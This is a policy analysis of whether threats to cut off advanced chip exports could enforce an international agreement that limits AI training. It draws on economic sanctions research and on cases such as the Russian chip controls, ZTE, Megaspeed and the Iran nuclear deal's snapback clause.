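Krishnamoorthi's objection goes further than Meeks's, because if controls are never bargaining chips, they can't be traded for limits on AI either. The damage comes from lifting a control in return for the wrong concession. Washington could reduce that damage by announcing that it will trade access to certain products, such as Blackwell chips and high-bandwidth memory, only for verified limits on AI, and then refusing other offers. After the past two years, Beijing would need to see a few such refusals before it believed the announcement.

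Linkage would also expose AI limits to disputes over other subjects. Suppose an agreement on AI alone has a 10% chance of breaking down each year, and so a 59% chance of lasting five years. If negotiators tie it to three other subjects with the same risk, and a breakdown in any one ends everything, the chance of lasting five years falls to 12%. Linkage can also make breakdowns rarer because each side has more to lose, as Poast's results on alliances suggest. But to bring the chance back to 59%, linkage would have to cut the yearly risk for each subject from 10% to about 2.6%.

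The US government expects to finish investigating Chinese manufacturing overcapacity by the end of 2026, and the investigation could lead to new tariffs just before the truce expires in January. If that truce included data centre inspections, a dispute over steel or electric cars could end them.

Disputes over other issues have disrupted arms control before. President Jimmy Carter and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the SALT II treaty on nuclear missiles in June 1979. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote, and the treaty never entered into force. Both governments still broadly kept to its limits for several years because each had its own reasons to want them.

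People who want to keep AI safety separate from trade, including Singer and Sheehan, hope to protect it from this kind of accident. Beijing's behaviour in November offers them some encouragement. Eight days after the US restricted rented computing, China extended the pause on its gallium, germanium and antimony ban until January 27, 2027. Zhao Minghao, of Fudan University's Center for American Studies, told The Straits Times that Beijing was keeping the AI dispute from spilling into the trade truce, but retained a "re-escalation switch" in case the next American restriction went further.

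The reply is that governments can't fully separate trade from AI. Leaders weigh every part of a relationship when they make foreign policy, and Davis treats such informal linkages as present in nearly all negotiations. Here, the same officials handle both subjects. If the AI talks were separate, negotiators would also have nothing to offer the country that gave up more. That hardly matters for an incident channel or for sharing test methods, which require little of either side and help both, so there is a good case for keeping those out of the trade talks entirely.

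A government would need some compensation for accepting binding limits on AI, and chips could provide it without involving unrelated goods such as soybeans. The two governments could give the exchange of chips for limits its own expiry date and agree that only a breach of the limits would stop deliveries. A tariff dispute would then give neither government a valid reason to stop deliveries or expel inspectors, though a determined government could still find a pretext.

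## What sanctions research says about threatened and imposed cutoffs

If chip deliveries could be stopped only for a breach of AI limits, a cutoff would be an economic sanction, in which one government (the sender) restricts trade with another (the target) to make it change its policy. Researchers have catalogued well over a thousand sanctions. Their estimates of how often sanctions work range from 4% to more than half, largely because they disagree about which cases to include and what counts as success.

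### The selection problem

Suppose governments threaten sanctions 100 times. In 40 cases the target gives in to the threat. The other 60 targets refuse, the governments impose sanctions, and 12 of those targets then give in. A researcher who looks only at imposed sanctions will find a success rate of 20%, although the governments got what they wanted 52 times out of 100. A target that would give in to sanctions has good reason to give in to the threat and avoid the damage, so governments end up imposing sanctions mostly on targets that are prepared to bear them.

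Hovi, Huseby and Sprinz (2005) acknowledge in *When Do (Imposed) Economic Sanctions Work?* that the bias can also run the other way, because a sender may learn from a refusal that sanctions are hopeless and drop the matter. If senders dropped 30 of the 60 refusals, but none of the 12 that sanctions would reverse, imposed sanctions would succeed in 12 of the remaining 30 cases, or 40% of the time, while the total would still be 52.

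### How often sanctions have worked

Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott made the first large count of sanctions cases. Their 1990 edition covers 115 cases since 1914, only five of which ended at the threat stage. They gave each case one score from 1 to 4 for how far the sender got its way and another for how much the sanctions contributed, then multiplied the two. They counted a product of 9 or more as a success, so a "somewhat successful" result with a "modest" contribution was enough. The third edition, *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007), extended the count to 174 cases.

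In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, Pape (1997) re-examined the 40 successes in the 1990 edition and accepted only five. He credited sanctions only if the target conceded a significant part of the demand and nothing else explained the concession better. Of the other 35 cases, he judged that force or foreign-backed coups had settled 18, the target had made no real concession in eight, six were trade disputes, and three were unclear. Elliott challenged this recoding in 1998, and Pape defended it in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*.

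One of the cases Pape removed was Suez, where Britain faced both an American threat to the pound and a Soviet nuclear threat within days. Pape credits the Soviet threat, while economists usually credit the American one. The data include so few successes that judgements like this one can change the result a lot. Pape's count also has the selection problem, because the list he re-examined included hardly any threats.

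*The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (Drezner, 2003) examines American threats of sanctions in disputes over trade barriers, labour standards and environmental rules. US law requires officials to announce these threats formally, so even those never carried out leave a record. The United States never imposed the sanctions in 69% of the 195 cases. Threats alone worked better than imposed sanctions in all three areas, though for trade the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

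These disputes concerned matters such as fishing methods, which are far removed from national security. Governments tend to keep security threats secret, but Drezner had earlier found 39 cases in which Russia used or threatened sanctions in the 1990s, compared with five on a standard list. Russia succeeded in 59% of Drezner's cases and 40% of those on the standard list.

The broadest record of threats is in Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi (2014), *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005*. They searched newspapers and news digests for sanctions cases of every kind and found 1,412, of which 567 never went beyond a threat. The table counts the negotiated settlements in their data as successes and the unknown outcomes as failures.

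| Source | Cases | Success at the threat stage | Success once imposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hufbauer and colleagues, 1990 edition | 115 | too few cases | 34% |
| Pape | the same 115 | too few cases | 4% |
| Drezner | 195 | 67% | 42% |
| Morgan and colleagues | 1,412 | 46% | 37% |

The gap in success rates between threats and imposed sanctions is 25 percentage points in Drezner's data but only 9 in the larger set. Imposed sanctions can still work, since more than half of the successes that Morgan and colleagues found came after the sender had imposed them. A few of those targets, though, had no chance to concede early because the sender gave no warning. The overall success rate falls from 41% to 27% if settlements no longer count and the target must give way at least partly.

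The Global Sanctions Database is larger still but leaves out threats. Its fourth release, described in *The Global Sanctions Data Base* (Yalcin, Felbermayr and colleagues, 2025), lists 1,547 cases from 1950 to 2023. Using an earlier release, The New York Times (2022) reported that senders had at least partly achieved about half of their stated goals and fully achieved about 35%. The database relies heavily on official statements about whether a sanction worked, and a government that wants to end an old policy has a reason to call it a success. In the first release, described in *The global sanctions data base* (Felbermayr, Yalcin and colleagues), the success rate rose until 1995 and then fell.

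The review *Economic Sanctions* (Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) concludes that targets change their policies in over half of cases when threatened sanctions are counted along with imposed ones. The true share may be higher, because no dataset can record a government that dropped a plan before anyone threatened sanctions.

### How a sanction can work after the threat has failed

A threat can fail because the target thinks it is a bluff, because the sanctions would hurt less than giving in, or because the target expects to be sanctioned whatever it does. Hovi and colleagues point out that a target that is right about this has no reason to give in later, since a bluffing sender won't impose sanctions, weak sanctions will still hurt less than giving in, and a target that will be sanctioned anyway gains nothing by conceding. Imposed sanctions can therefore succeed only if the target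 has made a mistake and then discovers it.

They give an example of each mistake. In 1933 the Soviet Union put British citizens on trial despite Britain's threat to restrict Soviet imports, probably because it thought the threat was empty. Britain imposed a broad embargo a week after the trial, and within months Moscow released the two it had jailed. Rhodesia's white government expected the sanctions that began in 1965 to fade, but they lasted until it accepted majority rule in 1979. Pape attributes that outcome to guerrilla war, so Rhodesia is the weakest of the three examples.

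The third is Libya, which refused to hand over two suspects in the 1988 Lockerbie bombing partly because it believed Washington would block any lifting of UN sanctions. It handed them over after a Security Council resolution stated that the sanctions would be suspended once it did. Chinese leaders could easily reach the same conclusion about a chip cutoff, since US chip controls existed before there was any AI agreement to break. A written rule for ending a cutoff would therefore matter as much as the rule for starting one.

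Dean Lacy and Emerson Niou reached a related result with a model in which neither side knows how determined the other is. Their model also implies that studies of imposed sanctions miss many successes. In it, imposed sanctions can make a target yield, but only if the governments choose among their options at random, with set probabilities. Hovi and colleagues show that imposed sanctions can also work without this randomness.

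In their game, the target doesn't know whether a violation will bring severe sanctions, mild ones or none. It would live with mild sanctions but give in to severe ones. Let $B$ be its gain from the violation, $S_L$ the cost of mild sanctions and $S_P$ the cost of severe ones. It suffers a share $\beta$ of the severe cost before giving in. If it expects severe sanctions with probability $p$ and mild ones with probability $q$, the payoffs in the model imply that it will risk a violation when

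$$(1-p)B > qS_L + p\beta S_P$$

Suppose the violation is worth 30 to the target, mild sanctions would cost it 10, severe ones would cost it 100, and it would suffer 40% of the severe cost before giving in. If the target puts the chance of mild sanctions at 30%, it will commit the violation as long as it thinks severe ones are less than about 39% likely. If severe sanctions follow, the target gives in, so the sender succeeds by imposing sanctions after failing to deter the violation by threatening them.

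The model assumes that giving in restores the earlier situation. That is roughly true for a country that stops a forbidden training run halfway, but a country that has finished the run can accept new inspections and keep a copy of the trained AI. If the target in this example kept its gain of 30 even after giving in, it would be deterred only if it thought severe sanctions were at least about 68% likely. Inspectors who catch a run early therefore make the same penalty more effective.

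### Why rivals resist what allies accept

Drezner (1998), in *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion*, argues that governments are most willing to use sanctions against the countries least likely to give in to them. A country that expects more conflict with the government imposing sanctions worries that conceding now will weaken it in later disputes. That government, in turn, worries less about harming a likely opponent.

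Suppose the target would lose 20 by conceding and 50 from a cutoff. An ally would concede. A rival might add another 40 for the advantage that the sender would gain in later disputes. Conceding would then mean a loss of 60, so the rival would accept the cutoff. If the sender would lose 10 from the cutoff, it might accept that loss to make a rival lose 50, but would hesitate to do the same to an ally. The usual result between rivals is a long deadlock.

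A limit on AI development is close to the worst case of this paradox, because conceding affects future military and economic strength. Limits that bound both countries would help. If American compliance reduced the rival's extra loss from 40 to 20, the rival would lose 40 in total by conceding and 50 from a cutoff, so the threat could work again. This gives Washington another reason to accept the shared limit that Beijing would probably demand.

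Rivals do sometimes concede. In 1990 President George H. W. Bush made approval of a Soviet trade deal depend on Mikhail Gorbachev pledging not to use force in Lithuania. Drezner counts this as a successful threat, but the concession didn't last long. In January 1991 Soviet troops stormed the television tower in Vilnius, killing more than a dozen people.

### Modest demands, high costs and partners

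Researchers often advise countries that use sanctions to make modest demands, but the older data support this only weakly. In the 1990 edition, sanctions succeeded 33% of the time when they sought modest policy changes, 25% when they sought major ones, and apparently 52% when they sought to destabilise a government. But Pape attributes nine of the eleven destabilisation successes to coups, invasions, guerrillas or the threat of force. In the newer data, attempts to destabilise governments often fail, which fits the advice. Felbermayr and colleagues report that about 40% of sanctions over human rights have ended in at least partial success and 15% in failure, with most of the rest still in force. Among sanctions with goals unrelated to security, those meant to change a specific policy, the category closest to a ceiling on training runs, have failed most often.

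Threats work better when the target expects heavy losses, but the total damage is a poor guide to the outcome. In 21 of the 40 successes claimed in 1990, the sanctions cost the target less than 1% of its national income, while Rhodesia lost 13% and held out for 14 years. Felbermayr and colleagues explain that a target compares its losses from sanctions with the value of what it would have to give up. The more Chinese leaders value AI, the more they would lose from a chip cutoff, but also from accepting the agreement's limits.

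Sanctions by several countries succeed more often than sanctions by one, at rates of 51% and 31% under Morgan and colleagues' strict definition of success. Part of the difference may come from the demands themselves, since other governments join more readily when they think a demand is reasonable. But partners also cut off alternative supplies, and for advanced chips a few partners would be enough to do that.

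Pressure on countries outside the coalition can matter even more. Research that Felbermayr and colleagues review found that US sanctions harmed Cuba more by discouraging other countries from trading with it than by stopping US trade. The foreign direct product rule works similarly by extending US controls to foreign-made chips.

### The chip controls on Russia

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States and its allies restricted sales of chips and other electronics to Russia. The US rules also covered many goods made abroad. TSMC stopped making processors for Russian designers, who had no domestic plant that could replace it.

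Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said in June 2022 that world chip exports to Russia had fallen by 90%. Traders then found routes through China, Hong Kong, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. The Kyiv School of Economics estimated that Russia imported about $2.5 billion of chips in 2022, up from $1.8 billion the year before. In the first ten months of 2023, by its count, Russia's imports of a wider group of goods used in weapons, including chips, were only 10% below their earlier level.

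Those figures are in dollars, so they overstate how many goods arrived. The Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies found that China's prices for export-controlled goods sold to Russia rose by 87% between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9% for the same goods sold elsewhere. If every supplier had raised its prices that much, spending 10% less would have bought about half as many goods. The controls probably reduced quantities much more than they reduced spending.

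Russia's overall trade followed a similar pattern. Yalcin and colleagues estimate that its trade with the countries that imposed the recent sanctions fell by about 24% relative to its trade with others. Enforcement varied, with the US and Canadian sanctions reducing trade most and the British and Japanese ones least. Russia's trade with India, China and Turkey grew more than rerouting alone would explain, perhaps enough to make up for its losses.

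The sanctions failed as coercion, since Russia was still fighting almost three years later. Felbermayr and colleagues wrote then that sanctions seldom make a government, especially an authoritarian one, stop a war it has begun. They had expected the sanctions not to stop the war but supported them anyway, because the cost might discourage other governments from starting wars.

A chip cutoff against China would differ from the one against Russia in ways that help the sender. Russia mostly needed ordinary chips, which many companies make and many shops sell. These chips are also a tiny part of the price of a missile, so Russia could afford to pay almost double for them. In contrast, chips account for most of the cost of an AI data centre, and if their prices rose 87%, a fixed budget would buy 47% fewer of them. Russia's loss of access to TSMC is a closer parallel, because Russia had no alternative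 plant.

Even so, AI hardware reached Russia. Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that an Indian drug company had shipped about 1,100 Dell servers designed for advanced AI chips, worth $300 million, to Russia over five months. At eight chips per server, they would hold nearly 9,000 chips. If all were H100s, they could complete a training run of $10^{25}$ FLOP in a little over a month. That is a small number of chips compared with China's stock, but a single company shipped the servers two years after the controls began.

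### What carries over to an AI agreement

The selection problem also applies to an AI agreement. A government that broke the agreement's limits would have known the penalty, so either it thought the gains were worth the cutoff or it doubted that the cutoff would come. Imposing the cutoff would therefore often fail to change its mind, even if the threat had prevented many other violations. The research also suggests writing the limits precisely, because threats work better when the demand is clear. A ceiling in FLOP is far clearer than a promise to develop AI responsibly.

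These success rates are a poor forecast of how well a chip cutoff would work against China. Nearly half of the cases in Morgan and colleagues' data are purely trade disputes, and senders are usually much larger than their targets, which keeps the cost to the sender low. China, however, could retaliate by restricting rare earths. It was the target in only about 45 of the 1,412 cases, and none of the datasets has a close precedent for a great power giving up part of a strategic technology under threat of sanctions. The paradox about rivals and the high stakes both suggest a success rate below the average for imposed sanctions, but there are too few comparable cases to estimate how far below.

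A cutoff may also work too slowly to stop a large training run. Half of the sanctions cases in the same data ended within a year, which is quick by diplomatic standards, but a large run may take only a few months. A cutoff would also take longer to affect a country that already has plenty of chips installed.

The datasets mostly measure whether a target decided to change its policy. Pape deliberately leaves out strategic embargoes, which are meant to deny a target goods, so his count of five successes can't be used to judge whether the chip controls have slowed Chinese AI.

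A cutoff after a violation could also work by slowing the violator. George Lopez and David Cortright argue that sanctions on Iraq succeeded before the 2003 war, even though Saddam Hussein never became cooperative, because they cut his revenue and blocked imports for weapons programmes while inspectors destroyed most of the weapons he already had. A chip cutoff that left a country unable to finish a forbidden training run would protect the other parties even if its government never gave in.

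## Whether a threat to cut off chips after a violation is believable

A threat to cut off chips prevents a violation only if the target expects the cutoff to follow. For that to happen, inspectors first have to detect the violation, and governments then have to agree on who was responsible and whether the violation is serious. The main supplier has to prefer punishing the violation to overlooking it, and other suppliers have to join in. The target must also believe that it will keep receiving chips if it complies.

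### From a violation to a cutoff

Suppose each of the first four steps has an 80% chance of happening once the one before it has. A violation then leads to a full cutoff with probability $0.8^4$, or about 41%. If the target would lose 100 from a cutoff and gain 30 from the violation, its expected loss from cheating is 41, which exceeds the gain, so it complies. If the chance that the supplier punishes the breach drops to 50%, the chance of a cutoff falls to about 26%. The expected loss is then smaller than the gain, so the target is better off cheating, even though the inspections are as good as before.

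Governments can take years to agree that a breach has happened. In 1983 American satellites found a large Soviet radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the 1972 treaty on missile defences did not allow one. The Soviet government said the radar was for tracking spacecraft and did not admit the violation until 1989. A training run is harder to identify than a building. A developer that went 5% over a FLOP ceiling could blame an accounting error, and its government could deny knowing about a hidden data centre.

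Even when everyone agrees on the facts, the supplier may not want to cut off chips. Suppose the target decides whether to comply, and if it violates the limits, the supplier decides how to respond. A violation harms the supplier by 60. With a cutoff, the supplier would gain 40 by slowing the violator and discouraging others, but it would lose 50: 10 in sales, 30 from retaliation and 10 from harm to other diplomacy. Carrying out the threat would therefore leave the supplier 10 worse off than not responding.

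| Outcome | Target | Supplier without a commitment | Supplier with a commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target complies | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Target violates, supplier overlooks it | +30 | −60 | −85 |
| Target violates, supplier cuts it off | −70 | −70 | −70 |

Without a commitment, the supplier loses 60 by overlooking the breach and 70 by punishing it, so it backs down. The target can predict this, so it cheats. The last column assumes that the supplier's leader has publicly promised a cutoff and would lose another 25, in votes and in standing with allies, by breaking the promise. Overlooking the breach would then lose the supplier 85, so punishing is the better choice. The target expects to lose 70 by cheating, so it complies, and the supplier never has to cut off chips.

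The target can weaken the supplier's commitment by threatening worse retaliation. If retaliation would reduce the supplier's payoff by 50 instead of 30, cutting off chips would leave the supplier with a payoff of −90, and it would back down despite its promise.

### Why a supplier might overlook a breach

A more generous agreement can make a threat to cut off chips harder to carry out, because suppliers would lose more sales. Supplying Blackwells to China could bring in far more than Nvidia's licensed sales there have so far, and the companies earning that money would lobby against stopping deliveries.

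Retaliation can hurt companies that have nothing to do with AI. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's plant in Guangdong, which packages simple chips for cars, and Honda had to cut production. The Dutch government suspended its order that November. A government that had just been through this would hesitate to withhold lithography machines in response to a training run that violated an AI agreement.

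Governments also nearly always have another summit coming up that they don't want to disrupt. AsiaOne reported that Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December 2026, where they would probably settle the future of the tariff truce. An official who found a violation now would have to report it a week or two before that meeting. A cutoff would do immediate harm, while the danger from one forbidden training run would be uncertain and might appear much later.

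### ZTE in 2018

The ZTE case tested a penalty written in advance. In March 2017 the Chinese telecoms company agreed to pay up to $1.19 billion for illegally shipping American technology to Iran and North Korea. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also drew up a seven-year ban on American supplies to ZTE, but suspended it as long as ZTE kept to the settlement. ZTE then told BIS that it had disciplined 39 employees and executives involved in the shipments, when it had paid most of them their full bonuses.

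On April 15, 2018, BIS activated the ban that halted ZTE's main operations. The ban also hurt American suppliers. Acacia Communications, a maker of optical parts, had earned about 30% of its 2017 revenue from ZTE, and its shares fell by roughly a third in a day.

Four weeks after the ban began, Trump announced that he and Xi were working to get ZTE back into business. He said Xi had asked him to look into the case, and connected it to the wider trade talks. In June ZTE agreed to pay another $1 billion, place $400 million in escrow, replace its board and accept American-appointed compliance monitors. BIS lifted the ban on July 13, after 89 days. The Senate had voted to restore the ban in its defence bill, but Congress dropped the provision from the final version.

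The United States had unusually good conditions for enforcing its ban on ZTE. ZTE had made false written statements, the penalty was already set out in writing, and Washington could impose it without help from allies. It carried out the threat and hurt ZTE, which lost about 7 billion yuan in 2018. But Washington did not keep the ban in place. A government planning a forbidden training run could expect a cutoff and still go ahead if it thought a call between leaders would end the cutoff within a few months.

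### The delay over Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, rents computing power in Southeast Asian data centres to Chinese companies. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that US officials suspect it of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China in violation of export controls. The Commerce and Justice Departments began investigating it in 2024. Commerce did not blacklist it until November 23, 2026, according to CBS News' *Trump administration adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist after Jensen Huang scandal*.

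Senior officials had heard the suspicions much earlier. According to sources cited in *Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick over China chip security* (Curi and Caputo, 2026), White House and intelligence officials had been pressing Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to act since autumn 2025. Lutnick received a memo on Megaspeed in May 2026, before a trip to China. The same sources said Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent confronted him about it in the White House Situation Room two days after the November midterm elections. The Commerce Department denied the conversation took place.

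Bessent made his criticism public, saying that the Treasury, Defense and State Departments had all wanted restrictions but only Commerce could impose them (Rogelberg 2026, *Scott Bessent says Treasury wanted to blacklist Megaspeed 'for months'*). Formally, a committee of several departments can blacklist a company by majority vote. But Commerce leads the committee and publishes its decisions, so a reluctant Commerce Secretary can hold them up. Curi and Caputo found that Commerce had added no companies to its Entity List for more than a year.

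Trump said Lutnick might have delayed because "you could have a blow-up with China," according to a CNN report cited in *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026). Trump added that relations with China were very good and that he understood both sides. But The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump aides Bessent, Lutnick clash over chip exports* cites a *Washington Post* report that Trump had told Lutnick three times to pursue more chip restrictions, and that Lutnick had resisted for fear of a trade war. Bessent played down the dispute after the Shenzhen summit.

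Lutnick had some reason to be cautious. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that even the eventual listing, which covered Megaspeed and six other companies, cited only a "significant risk" of diversion and did not say that any had occurred. The truce had restored American access to rare earths, and an official could reasonably hesitate to endanger it over a suspicion. But an AI violation might look just as uncertain at first, and officials would then have equally good reason to wait.

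The Commerce Department made the listing only after a scandal over ties between Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, and a former Megaspeed executive. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations said the listing had "ZERO effect" because it left out a key provision, according to Raw Story's *'Zero effect!' Expert spots critical flaw in Trump admin's toothless chips crackdown* (2026).

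Delay had already weakened export controls in another case. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce a Biden-era rule on chip exports, which left an opening for sales to Chinese companies outside China. The department took about a year to close it. The Standard's *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms* cites an industry source who estimated that exporters had shipped hundreds of thousands of chips by then.

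### The rule on overseas data centres

A week before the Megaspeed listing, the administration released its rule on rented computing, which applies to overseas data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China and other countries under US arms embargoes. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. That is about 760 H100s, which would need a little over a year to complete a training run of $10^{25}$ FLOP. Data centres that are linked to work as one are counted together.

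Exporters need a licence if they know that chips will go to such a data centre. Data centres that already served these customers have until February 17, 2027, 90 days, to get one or "face future export restrictions". According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the bureau will "consider" penalties for countries that tolerate evasion, but it promises no more than that. The penalties could be import restrictions, tighter chip licensing or a lower status under US export controls. The rule also gives Lutnick wide discretion over which buyers need more safeguards, according to Wang's *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole Ahead Of Trump Meeting* (2026).

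Commerce released the rule, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Commerce, which resisted the rule, must now enforce it. McGuire, who was very critical of the Megaspeed listing, called the rule the first good-faith effort in a year and a half to close loopholes.

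The rule is still evidence that Washington will sometimes accept friction with Beijing over chips, even just before a summit. Beijing protested but left its mineral controls suspended, so the blow-up Lutnick feared has not happened so far. Washington's loss from retaliation may therefore be smaller than the 30 in the payoff table. But a complete cutoff would hurt China far more than the rule does and would probably bring a stronger response.

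### Assurance

The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that a threat has to come with a promise. Someone who says "one more step and I shoot" must also mean that he won't shoot if the other person stops. This believable promise not to penalize a party that complies is called assurance. Without it, a threat can fail even if it is certain to be carried out, as first happened with Libya.

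Let $p$ be the chance of a cutoff if the target violates the limits, $u$ the chance of one even if it complies, $L$ its loss from a cutoff and $B$ its gain from the violation. The threat works only if

$$(p-u)L > B$$

Suppose the chance of a cutoff after a violation ($p$) is 41%, and the target would lose 100 from a cutoff and gain 30 from a violation. It will then comply only if it thinks the chance of an undeserved cutoff ($u$) is below about 11%. Lowering $u$ by ten percentage points strengthens the incentive to comply as much as raising $p$ by ten points.

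The political scientist Reid Pauly argues in *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (2024) that governments face an assurance dilemma, because measures that make a threat more believable can also make the target less confident that it will be spared if it complies. A government that assembles a coalition and writes sanctions into law shows that it can punish, but it also gives the target reason to wonder whether the coalition will stand down, or the legislature will repeal the law, once the target gives in.

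The November rule made American threats more believable, but it also gave Beijing more reason to expect restrictions whatever China does. Tang reports that senators have proposed letting Congress review licences for advanced chip sales to China. Such a law might help enforce an AI agreement by stopping a president from overlooking a breach. It would also let Congress block deliveries even if China had complied.

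### The Iran nuclear agreement and its snapback

In July 2015 Iran reached an agreement with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. It accepted limits on uranium enrichment and inspections by the IAEA in return for relief from sanctions. The Western governments worried that Russia or China would veto any attempt to restore UN sanctions if Iran cheated. The negotiators therefore included a snapback, a clause that restores suspended penalties without a new vote to impose them. It worked as follows:

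1. A party that suspected a breach took its complaint to a joint commission, which had 15 days to settle it.
2. If that failed, foreign ministers had another 15 days. A panel of three could give a non-binding opinion during the same period.
3. The commission had 5 more days to consider the panel's opinion.
4. A party that was still dissatisfied, and thought the breach significant, could notify the UN Security Council.
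5. The Council had 30 days to pass a resolution continuing the sanctions relief. If it passed none, the old sanctions returned.

The fifth step reversed the usual effect of the veto. Sanctions returned by default unless the Security Council passed a resolution to continue the relief, so Russia could not block their return, while any of the three Western permanent members could veto the resolution. The whole procedure took up to 65 days, unless the parties agreed by consensus to extend the early deadlines. With 3 million H100-equivalents, a country could complete two thirds of a $10^{28}$ FLOP training run in 65 days, so an AI agreement would need a faster procedure or a right to suspend chip deliveries during the dispute.

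The agreement broke down without anyone using the snapback. The IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits, but in May 2018 Trump withdrew the United States and restored American sanctions. He argued that the limits expired too soon and did not cover Iran's missiles. The European governments opposed the withdrawal and tried to keep trade going, but their companies left Iran because the American sanctions also threatened foreign firms that did business there. The French oil company Total gave up a large gas project within months.

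Iran's only remedy was to stop complying. It waited a year and then exceeded the limits in stages, reaching 60% enrichment, close to weapons grade, in 2021. China would be in a similar position under an AI agreement. Promises of continued supply from the Netherlands or South Korea would give it little assurance if Washington could use its foreign direct product rule to stop their companies from delivering.

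In August 2020 the Trump administration tried to use the snapback provision to restore UN sanctions on Iran. Thirteen of the other fourteen Security Council members objected, most of them because the United States had left the nuclear deal. The administration declared the sanctions restored, other governments ignored the declaration, and the Biden administration withdrew it the next year. A provision like this is useful only if the governments that must enforce the penalty accept that the government invoking it has the right to do so.

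Britain, France and Germany could have used the snapback once Iran began exceeding the limits in 2019, but they waited six years in the hope of reviving the agreement. They notified the Security Council on August 28, 2025, seven weeks before the clause expired. By then Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and Iran had accumulated about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. A resolution to continue sanctions relief got only four votes on September 19. A Russian and Chinese proposal to delay sanctions for six months failed a week later, and the sanctions returned on September 28.

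The reversed veto therefore worked as designed, but Russia and China rejected the result and said they would not treat the sanctions as binding. The restored sanctions also added little, because American sanctions already restricted most of Iran's trade. By late November Iran had ended its arrangement with the IAEA for resuming inspections. A supplier that has already imposed penalties before a breach has less left to threaten, and imposing them afterwards may also end inspections.

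### Ways to make a cutoff more believable

An automatic trigger would stop deliveries as soon as inspectors reported a breach. This would make a violation harder to overlook, but it would also punish countries for false alarms. Suppose a real breach has a 5% chance of happening each year, and that inspectors raise an alarm in 90% of the years with a breach and 5% of the years without one. Just over half of all alarms would then be false, and countries could no longer trust that complying would protect their chip supply.

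Governments can also stop their own automatic restrictions from taking effect. When the Affiliates Rule was due to return automatically in November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security postponed it under a law that let it do so without prior notice or comment, according to its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026). Only an obligation to other governments, or a law passed by Congress, would make such a postponement much harder. Either would also take away flexibility that a president might need in a crisis.

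Requiring an independent finding of breach before a cutoff would reduce false alarms. If a second group of equally accurate inspectors, working separately, had to confirm each alarm, only about 6% of cutoffs would be mistaken. But the two groups would miss 19% of real breaches, compared with 10% for one group. Confirmation would also take longer, and suppliers would give up some freedom to act on secret intelligence they couldn't show the inspectors. If suppliers promised not to cut off chips without a finding, countries would have more reason to trust that complying would keep their supply safe. The IAEA's reports that Iran was complying with the nuclear deal did not stop Trump from leaving it in 2018, but they helped keep the other governments from following him.

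Graded penalties suit small or doubtful breaches. Suppliers might hold back one delivery after a late report, stop all new chips after a refused inspection, and withdraw parts and rented computing after a forbidden training run. A small penalty imposed by mistake does little damage and is easy to reverse, so suppliers are more likely to act. But the target may decide that a breach is worth a small penalty. It can also commit a series of breaches that are each too small to justify a serious dispute. And each step up the scale gives suppliers another chance to back down.

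With a deposit, the target would put up money or chips in a third country and lose them after a breach. The supplier would avoid most of the lost sales, so it would have less reason to overlook the violation. ZTE's $400 million in escrow was such a deposit. Iran made a larger one in 1981 as part of the settlement of the hostage crisis with the United States. It put $1 billion into an account with a Dutch bank to pay American claims, and agreed to top it up whenever it fell below $500 million. An independent tribunal in The Hague decided the claims, and American claimants have received over $2 billion.

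The supplier could make a deposit too, which the target would receive if the supplier stopped deliveries without a finding of breach. That would give Beijing more assurance than a promise. But deposits have to be very large to matter when a lead in AI is at stake, and once a target has lost its whole deposit, the deposit no longer gives it a reason to comply. Paying out in stages would help, and holding the money for an appeal period would let the tribunal correct a mistaken finding of breach.

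### Sharing the decision among suppliers

The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control the main chokepoints, so they could decide on a cutoff jointly. The voting rule would matter a great deal. Suppose each government independently had an 80% chance of voting for a cutoff after a real breach and a 10% chance after a false alarm.

| Votes needed for a cutoff | Chance after a real breach | Chance after a false alarm |
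|---|---|---|
| All five | 33% | 0.001% |
| Three of five | 94% | 0.9% |
| Any one | over 99.9% | 41% |

A majority rule looks far better than the others, but its benefit would be smaller in practice. Real governments would read the same inspection report and face pressure from Beijing at the same time, so their votes would tend to go the same way. A government that voted against a cutoff and lost would also have to stop its own companies' exports.

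The United States and its allies had a stricter system during the Cold War. From 1949 to 1994 they coordinated their controls on exports to communist countries through an informal committee called CoCom. Any member could veto another's sale of a restricted item, much like the last row of the table, and the allies often resented how Washington used its veto. The system did not prevent cheating. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan secretly sold the Soviet Union machines for making quieter submarine propellers, and a Norwegian company supplied the control systems.

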